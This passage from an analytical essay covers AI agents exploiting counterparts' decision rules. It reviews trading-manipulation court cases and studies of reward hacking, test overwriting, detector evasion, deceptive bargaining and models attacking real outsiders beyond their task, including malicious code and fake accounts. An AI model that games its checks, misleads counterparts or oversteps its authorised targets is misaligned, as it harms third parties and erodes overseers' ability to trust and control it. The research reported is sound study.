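A Norwegian court convicted two day traders of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* recounts that they won an appeal, prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, and the Supreme Court cleared them in 2012. The men had argued that predicting how a program would react was not market manipulation. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* adds that two expert witnesses called their trading common market practice.

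The legal question was whether the traders had manipulated the market, which is narrower than whether they had treated Timber Hill fairly. *Robotsaken* ("The robot case"), a set of slides by a Norwegian prosecutor (Knudsen, 2012), lists man against robot, David against Goliath and manipulation of a counterparty as possible ways to see the case. It then identifies the issue as whether the orders or trades were likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or had held the price at an artificial level.

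Larsen and Veiby's trades were real. They paid for the shares they bought and delivered the shares they sold, and Timber Hill's program set the prices. Their case is the best legal support for the owner's-risk view, but it comes from a market where professional traders expect others to profit from their mistakes, so it is hard to apply to a gym's booking site.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, also moved prices by placing orders that other traders would react to. Unlike the Norwegians, he did not want many of his orders to result in trades. His program worked roughly like this:

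1. It placed a small order to buy, slightly below the current price.
2. It placed much larger orders to sell, which made supply look plentiful.
3. Other traders and their programs lowered their prices, and someone filled the small order.
4. The program cancelled the large orders, then did the same in reverse to sell at a higher price.

The cycle could take less than a second. Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) describes testimony from the program's designer, who said that Coscia had asked for it to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders would "pump the market". A jury convicted Coscia of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. He received a three-year prison sentence in 2016, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*.

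American law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Michael Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone fast enough could have traded with him while they were open. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2017, distinguishing a trader who cancels because something has changed from one who never wanted the order filled (Ripple, 2017, *USA v. Michael Coscia*). Coscia's orders gave a false signal of his willingness to trade, which other traders could not check.

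A defender of the owner's-risk view can accept this result because a statute forbade the move. But under that statute, a large order followed by a quick cancellation can be lawful or criminal depending on what the trader intended when placing it, so looking only at the move is not enough. An AI agent that learned the pattern by trial and error may have no such intention, although other traders would lose just as much.

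### A default price on a failing platform

In *Quoine v B2C2*, nobody set off a rule deliberately. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. The judgment of the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a chain of automatic responses in April 2017:

1. After Quoine changed some passwords, its own program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. It stopped placing orders, and the market for trading ether against bitcoin nearly emptied.
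2. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the orders it could see. With too few of them, it used a fallback default of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate.
3. Quoine's platform calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's own terms made filled orders irreversible.

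Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void on this ground only if the other side knew of the mistake. But both sides' programs had made these contracts without anyone watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the state of mind of the person who wrote B2C2's program. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and had set out to take advantage of that mistake. The court looked at the whole period from the writing of the program until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only what the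 programmer thought while writing it.

Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains. B2C2's programmer had chosen the default to protect the company when its program lacked enough market data, and had not foreseen Quoine's failure. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

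The majority's rule protects a company that gets a windfall from an ordinary safeguard. It gives much less protection to a company whose programmer notices that the other platform is failing and leaves the program running to profit from it. The buyer that causes timeouts would have even less protection, because it knows why the price is low before its first purchase.

The rule also suits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, because their designer has effectively chosen each response in advance. But an agent built on a language model might discover the failure during the trade, record it in its written reasoning and continue without its developer or user knowing. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether that record would count as knowledge. Mance's approach works better here because it depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the prices.

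### Is anything the code allows permitted?

A radical version of the owner's-risk view, often called "code is law", holds that users may do whatever blockchain software will execute. Avraham Eisenberg made a similar argument after taking about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency lending and trading platform, in October 2022.

Mango let users borrow against the value of their holdings. Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, then borrowed against his holdings. Prosecutors say he had no intention of repaying. A high market price was enough to get the loan, though the rule was meant to allow loans only when the holdings could cover them. Eisenberg called his actions a legal trading strategy, but a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

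The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He threw out the two commodities convictions because the charges should not have been tried in New York, as Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) note in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service, that nothing showed its "borrow" function carried a duty to repay, and that Eisenberg had told the platform nothing untrue because it measured the collateral's value itself.

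Even this ruling didn't make the code the only standard. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed Eisenberg's conduct on other trading platforms by its effect on the wider market, not by Mango's design. The other users of that market had not agreed to Mango's rules.

Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. They also noted that people could change or pause Mango's software, and compared it to the programs banks use to approve loans. The comparison is a good one. Few people would say that a bank had agreed to a fraudulent loan because its software approved the application. But a bank's borrowers sign a promise to repay,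 which is why the user guide matters so much to the appeal.

Lawyers soon cited Eisenberg's acquittal in defense of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and went on trial over about $25 million they took from trading bots in April 2023. According to *Court dispatch*, a DL News report of a hearing, the lawyers argued that the brothers, like Eisenberg, had merely used a design flaw.

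The bots were *sandwich bots*, which profit by placing their own trades just before and after someone else's order. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains how the brothers turned this rule against them:

1. The brothers placed eight orders as bait, and the bots arranged trades around them in a proposed block, a batch of transactions waiting to join the Ethereum blockchain.
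2. A relay, the software that passes such blocks along, had to receive a signed summary before releasing the contents. The brothers' summary had two important fields set to zero.
3. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents anyway. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own.

In one of the bots' trades, $2.3 million bought $8.25 worth of another token.

A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. Fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior" of the relay, which never checked them. She also described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", though she accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of the software.

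Oddly, this reasoning means prosecutors might have had a better case if the relay had checked the fields and wrongly accepted them. It makes sense as an account of deception, since nobody can be deceived by a statement they ignore, but it is less convincing as an account of fairness because it gives the least protection to the least careful owner. Clarke did not claim to settle what was fair. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she wrote that the question was not whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral".

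People who exploit blockchain software cannot count on an acquittal either. In October 2026 another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a security consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that prosecutors accused him of exploiting software bugs. The defence argued in its opening that prosecutors could not prove who had been at the keyboard, which is different from arguing that the code allowed it.

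### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should treat others, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Neither document directly covers the timeout.

In the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to stay within the scope of a task, to limit side effects their users would not want, and to assume that users generally want to obey the law and avoid causing harm. To guard against attempts to exploit the models themselves, it also says that text from websites, files and tools has no authority to instruct them. Its main honesty rule is about not misleading the user, and an agent that saves its user money at a seller's expense has not done that. The seller is therefore protected mainly by the assumption that users want to obey the law and avoid harm.

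Anthropic gives more attention to outsiders in the constitution it published in January 2026. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should treat other agents it works with much like colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some caution. If it can't finish a task as specified, it should report this rather than bypass a safeguard.

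Anthropic's honesty standard also covers false impressions created by technically true statements, which would rule out a forged outage message and probably a disguise like the false name in the server experiment. The standard applies less clearly to the oversized request, which contains no statement. The seller's program has no beliefs to mislead, although the seller still acts on a false impression of its database. A model could reasonably decline because the trick harms the seller, but it would have to work that out from general principles.

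Anthropic suggests checking messages between agents by asking whether the humans Claude works for would approve of the messages if they fully understood them. This is a good way to catch agents plotting against their users, but it does little to protect a counterpart such as the seller, whose approval the check doesn't require. A user may fully understand the timeout trick and be happy with the price.

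Both companies rely partly on the law to protect outsiders, though the courts have left much of this area unsettled. The companies also ask their models to avoid harm, but hard bargaining harms the other side too. Neither document explains how to tell whether the other side simply lost a negotiation or had one of its system's defaults abused.

### Three questions to ask

A reader can judge most cases by asking whose rules govern the interaction, whether a false signal triggered the other system's response, and whether that system's owner would still want the decision rule to apply if they knew the facts.

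| Case | Do the governing rules settle it? | Did a false signal produce the response? | Would the owner still want the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff in poker | Yes, they allow it | Yes | No |
| Coscia's decoy orders | Yes, they forbid them | Yes | No |
| B2C2's sales at the default price | Largely, since filled orders were final | No | No |
| Trades against Timber Hill's program | No rule broken, in the Supreme Court's view | Apparently not | No |
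| Eisenberg's loans | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Oversized request to the seller | No | No | No |
| Cancelling a stranger's gym booking | No | Arguably, since only the holder should cancel | No |

The last column is the same in every row because owners rarely want the losses they suffer. The third question alone would make every bluff unfair, so explicit rules and well-known customs come first. They allow bluffing in poker and prohibit spoofing. The booking site's missing check doesn't count as permission, because a gap that nobody noticed is not a custom. Where the rules don't cover a move, it is unfair if a false signal produces the response.

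If there was no false signal, fairness depends on the kind of counterpart. Timber Hill was trading for profit against people who were doing the same, so its objection to losing money counts for little. The seller and the gym were offering a service, and their customers had no reason to think they were in a contest. In those cases, fairness should depend on what the owner would likely say if asked, which makes the oversized request unfair even though it contains nothing false.

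The third question can be hard for an outsider to answer. Suppose a buyer's agent never causes a timeout but detects that the database fails every morning at nine, and buys then. The outage is real, so the intended condition holds. The seller chose the default because it loses $20 on the sale but keeps a customer whose later order is worth $30. If the agent also buys at the normal price on other occasions, the seller should still want the rule to apply. If it buys only during outages, the seller loses $20 each time and gets no later normal-price order. The agent can tell which of these cases applies, but the seller's program can't at the time of the sale.

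## Can training teach an agent to respect what a counterpart is for?

Developers' written rules leave a case like the oversized request to the model's own judgement, so what the model does there depends largely on its training. A developer who wants restraint can reward the agent for its task and subtract a penalty whenever it makes a counterpart's trigger fire without the intended condition:

reward = r − λn

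Here r is the usual reward for the task, n is the number of false triggers and λ is the penalty for each one. In the invented example, the buyer's agent causes a timeout and pays $80 instead of $130, saving $50. If r is the money saved, any penalty above $50 makes the trick unprofitable, provided the developer detects every false trigger. A developer who detects only one in four needs a penalty above $200.

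If n counts every misfire, the formula also penalizes the agent for misfires it can't prevent. Some of the seller's timeouts, for example, happen because the database is working but briefly slow, even though nobody has overloaded it. Penalizing the agent for these teaches it only to avoid sellers with slow databases. In a simulation, the developer can replay the same moment with an ordinary request and apply the penalty only if that request would have gone through.

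The penalty should also exempt false triggers that the governing rules allow, or it would train a poker program never to bluff. It does not cover the reverse trick, in which an agent keeps a trigger from firing when it should, for example by splitting a large payment into payments too small to trigger a fraud check.

### Where the intended condition comes from

The seller's log records that a timeout occurred, but not its purpose. Someone has to specify that purpose before anyone can count false triggers.

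People could review past dealings and label the false triggers. Reviewers know the customs of a market and can recognise an obvious abuse that no manual mentions. But they need to see the counterpart's side, such as the load on the database. At the 0.8% exploit rate that Thaman measured with every defence in place, they would also have to read about 125 runs to find each example. The labels would cover only the counterparts that somebody had reviewed.

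The counterpart's documentation is easier to obtain, and it comes from the owner. But manuals tend to explain what a system does more fully than why. The organisers of the 2003 trading contest published the suppliers' pricing formula, and the entrants used it to buy at half price. Owners can also write documentation to suit themselves. If a seller stated in its terms that every discount was only for customers who would later pay full price, an agent that accepted this would pass up bargains it was entitled to take.

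A model could instead infer the intended condition from the counterpart's design. A seller would have little reason to quote last month's price if it could look up today's, so the default is probably meant for real outages. This reasoning works with unfamiliar counterparts and needs no help from the owner, but the agent may gain from inferring the wrong condition.

Anthropic found signs of this when it reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the systems it had reached were simulated. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

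A separate copy of the model therefore seems a better judge of the intended condition than the agent. It should probably see the evidence without the agent's commentary. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty in training by building the counterpart. A developer who writes a simulated seller knows exactly when its default should apply, just as Roth and colleagues knew where they had planted opportunities to cheat, and can then compute the penalty without labels or manuals. It is still uncertain whether an agent that learns restraint with simulated sellers will show it with real ones.

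### A penalty in practice

In the experiment where the small model Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its own tests, the researchers tried such a penalty, subtracting points whenever a detector flagged an answer as a cheat. With a perfect detector, cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one run, and the cheating rate averaged 15% across runs.

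The scoring explains how this could happen. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for using the right format, and a successful cheat earned the same 3.5. If the detector caught the cheat, the model lost 3 points and kept 0.5, the same score it usually got for an honest failure. If the detector caught 90% of cheats, a cheat earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, so the model still scored higher by cheating on a problem it couldn't solve than by failing honestly.

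A penalty above 3.33 would have reversed this. But an inaccurate detector also flags honest answers, so a larger penalty discourages good work too. In the study, penalties from less accurate detectors did more damage to the model's programming performance.

A detector's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether using it as a penalty would prevent cheating. One detector that read the model's internal activity was right only 80% of the time, yet the model did not learn to cheat in any of the runs that used it as a penalty. The researchers suspect that this detector picked up early signs of cheating.

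These results have two limitations. The final tests changed the name of the function that the model could overwrite, but not the kind of loophole, so they don't show that the lesson would carry over to a timeout or a booking site. In some runs, the model appeared to learn to evade the detector, for instance by writing longer answers. A detector is another counterpart with decision rules, and a model can learn to exploit its weaknesses during training, as it can with any other scorer.

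### Training for profit alone

Without any penalty, an agent learns whatever conduct raises its reward. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how this affects honesty in bargaining. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a minimum. In each round, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

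The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for its share of the gain from trade. They trained it as the buyer, the seller, or both at once. When they trained only one side, the other side's model stayed fixed.

GPT-5.2 then rated the agents on two scales. The honesty scale ran from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. The credulity scale ran from 0 (ignoring the other side's claims) to 4 (trusting them completely).

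Training got the agents better prices. On a scale where the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training algorithm. But honesty fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for the trained sellers. One trained seller reached an average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on deals it should have refused. Like the Go adversaries, this seller was trained against a fixed opponent.

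Training for profit did not make agents less trusting. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points, and this effect recurred in about ten separate training runs.

Nobody had rewarded the agents for misleading anyone, but doing so evidently helped them. When the researchers blocked messages, the trained buyers' price advantage almost disappeared, so it must have come from what they wrote. The trained sellers kept their higher prices without messages, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that sellers relied on aggressive offers instead. That may understate the role of the messages, because in one condition the trained sellers' deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when they could not write. Their messages probably helped get those offers accepted.

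When both sides had learned from profit, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. Honesty also fell with goods at three higher price levels and when a second model did the rating.

All the training used one small model with its written reasoning switched off, so larger models might respond differently. But larger models were not especially honest without the training. In tests of five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, when only one party knew the other's limit, that party's honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for claims that are misleading but technically true.

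### How cheating spreads

The trained bargainers misled others in the game that had rewarded them for it. An Anthropic study published in November 2025 found that cheating in training could also lead to misconduct that nobody had rewarded. Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and the models learned to cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and try to undermine oversight.

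Anthropic limited the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. In four experiments where models learned from examples, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had found that explicitly asking for an unwanted behavior in the training prompts made a model less likely to learn it. In Anthropic's study, models trained with the permission still cheated, but their other conduct did not deteriorate in the same way. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to disregard what people want only when the cheating goes against its instructions.

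Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. They also scored worse on tests of other misconduct, such as one in which an AI trading assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such change, and runs with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" mostly showed none either.

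The researchers then tried to instil the same attitude before the model learned to cheat, instead of through the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that opinion when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor the prompt.

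This result suggests that having a model read about respect for counterparts may not be enough to teach it. The model may correctly describe the purpose of a timeout, and approve of it, but still learn something else from later rewards. However, the documents in this experiment had to overturn the model's existing link between cheating and bad conduct. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating to unrelated ethical opinions, the models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Respect for counterparts might be easier to instil than approval of cheating, because it fits better with what models have already learned about good conduct.

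Inoculation prompting doesn't always help. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) also replicated Anthropic's study but, according to Jose and Stastny, measured no benefit from the prompts in the models tested. Where the method does work, it limits the consequences of cheating more than the cheating itself. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, it gave only modest and highly variable protection against learning the trick.

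A later Anthropic experiment came closer to how companies train their models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were hackable. In simulated hacking tests, the resulting model attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In one test, it attacked Hugging Face after reading notes by an earlier agent that had considered doing so and stopped for ethical reasons. Before the extra training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

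The habit had started with scorers and spread to third parties whose only connection to the scoring was that attacking them could raise the score. This is stronger evidence than the gap between the two DeepSeek models that rewarded cheating causes wider harm, because those models differed in more than one way. But the model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear scorer or a harmful way to earn more reward, so a developer who checked its attitude to counterparts when it had nothing to gain would probably have found nothing wrong.

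### Rewards for moral conduct

If cheating can spread from one kind of counterpart to another, restraint might too. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested a version of this idea with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

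Tennant and colleagues rewarded language-model agents for moral conduct, as defined by two traditions in ethics. One judges actions by whether they follow a rule, the other by their consequences. With the payoffs above, a rule-based reward could subtract a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the last round. Defecting on such a partner gains 2 extra points, so any penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better choice. A consequence-based reward could add both players' points together, which gives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

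The rule-based reward closely resembles the penalty formula. A partner that cooperates because the agent has a good record relies on a trust assumption, which the agent exploits by defecting. The record of moves shows when this has happened, so nobody needs to work out what the partner's rule is for.

An agent that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this with moral rewards, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were too similar to the training game to prove much about generalisation. The objection seems right here, because a player in each game chooses from a small table of moves with known payoffs. An agent shopping online has to act without one, and may have to notice for itself that a slow request has harmed anyone.

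Learning from examples has shown similar promise and limits. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on a fairly small set of examples generated from a mathematical description of either selfish or moral preferences. The two agents played quite differently, but both sometimes acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs about the other player.

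### Influencing how a counterpart learns

Some counterparts learn from how an agent treats them. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the counterpart will learn. Depending on what the agent wants, the counterpart may learn to cooperate or to submit to extortion.

Suppose a shaper and a learner play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The shaper defects if the learner defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates with probability p. A learner that always cooperates earns an average of 3p per round, one that always defects earns 1, and one that alternates earns 2p + 0.5. Always cooperating is therefore the learner's best policy whenever p is above one half.

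| Shaper's p | Learner always cooperates | Learner alternates | Learner always defects | Shaper's earnings if the learner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

When p is 1, the shaper rewards cooperation in full and both players earn 3. When p is 0.6, the learner still does best by cooperating, but it earns less than half as much as the shaper. A shaper that maximizes only its own points will choose the second policy.

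*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the first study of opponent shaping with language models. It made one of two learning agents a shaper and found that the agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. The shaper didn't need access to the other model's internals, so an ordinary trading partner could in principle do the same.

The penalty formula would not prevent the extortion in this example. The learner cooperates because it has learned, correctly, that cooperating earns it the most points, so there is no false trigger. By contrast, the exploiter of the no-regret learner described earlier used 500 rounds to build up totals that were misleading about what would happen next. A reward that counts both players' points does discourage the extortion, since the total is 6 per round when p is 1 and only 5.6 when p is 0.6.

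### A model that knew its target was real

To respect a counterpart, an agent has to act on what it knows about the other side. A test in July 2026 gave the UK's AI Security Institute reason to doubt that a leading model would. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access turned on and the safeguards that normally block hacking turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

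Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case for the Institute, simulating every outside response. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

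After about four such edits, which added evidence about who would suffer, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet its attack rate did not fall, and with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to align Mythos 5 may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also think the model engaged in motivated reasoning. It often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human developers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack. They had no access to information about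 the model's training, so their account of the cause is tentative.

Anthropic found that only unambiguous evidence could stop Mythos 5 in one of its own incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to much weaker evidence. In another incident, it had assumed that a real company was a legitimate target, and it attacked significantly less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

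In the Institute's replay, six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
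| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates do not all have the same explanation. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models mainly gave the right reason, that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but they were also much better at recognising that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

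### Strangers, hard tasks and exploitation

Even if training produces restraint, the agent may show it only towards familiar counterparts. Mythos 5's behaviour gives some support for this. In the shared-server experiment, it ended 98% of its conflicts with copies of itself in a truce, but in the hacking exercises it was the model most willing to attack an outsider. The two settings differed in many other ways, so unfamiliarity may not be the cause.

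Some evidence suggests that good training can generalize beyond its own examples. Anthropic reports that adding more environments designed to teach aligned behavior reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. This is encouraging because an agent can use biased reasoning to justify ignoring a condition its counterpart intended. The result doesn't show how much harmful conduct the extra training prevented.

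A developer could test transfer more directly by leaving one kind of counterpart out of training. An agent might train with simulated timeouts, resignation thresholds and fallback defaults, then be tested on a reputation system. If it exploited new sellers' lack of history as often as an agent without this training, it would have learned only to avoid the specific exploits covered in training.

A second worry is that an agent will lose its restraint when it can't succeed honestly. On Thaman's benchmark, every model cheated more on the harder tasks. In an Anthropic hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the Institute's 100 exercises, the two newer models attempted an attack in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests count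 different things, and the newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's test only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. Still, the difference is consistent with restraint weakening when there is no honest way to succeed.

The penalty formula predicts this too. If success is worth 1, the penalty for a false trigger is also 1, and the developer detects half of false triggers, exploiting gives an average reward of 0.5. An agent would then maximize its expected reward by acting honestly if it had an 80% chance of succeeding that way, but by exploiting if that chance were 10%.

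A developer can change this by rewarding the agent for stopping and reporting that it has failed. If the report earns a reward of b, an honest agent with a 10% chance of success expects 0.1 + 0.9b, which is more than 0.5 if b is above about 0.44. This reward need not teach the agent to give up early, because trying first and reporting only after a failure earns more than reporting at once, unless the attempt itself reduces the reward. ImpossibleBench offers some support for this approach, since GPT-5 cheated far less there when it could stop and ask for a human, even without extra training.

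Critics can also object that considerate agents are easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but may leave models more open to exploitation by selfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent rewarded for both players' points will keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, because cooperating yields 5 points in total and defecting yields 2. The partner gets all 5 points.

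The rule-based penalty does not have this effect because it applies only to defecting against a partner that has cooperated. The agent can still defend itself against a defector and earn 1 instead of 0. Similarly, an agent that won't cause a false timeout can still refuse a bad offer, compare prices or stop dealing with a cheat. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to training an agent to care about its counterpart's profits than to training it not to set off false triggers.

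Training an agent to be ruthless does little to protect it from exploitation. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) notes that language-model negotiators accept unfavourable offers and remain vulnerable to adversarial persuasion. Training for profit made the buyers in the rice market slightly more trusting. In the contract experiment by Sajja and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was the supplier that cheated cooperative partners most often, and it also lost the most to partners that cheated from the start. Developers who want agents to resist exploitation will have to train for that separately.

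An agent that respects purposes could itself be exploited. If it gives up a low price whenever the seller claims it was a mistake, dishonest sellers will make that claim about every bargain. One safeguard is to base the judgement on the agent's own actions. An agent that sent an ordinary request and got a low price can keep the bargain unless other evidence, such as a price of a few cents for goods worth $100, shows that something has gone wrong. An agent that got the low price by sending thousands of items to make the database time out can tell that the price was a mistake without hearing from the seller.
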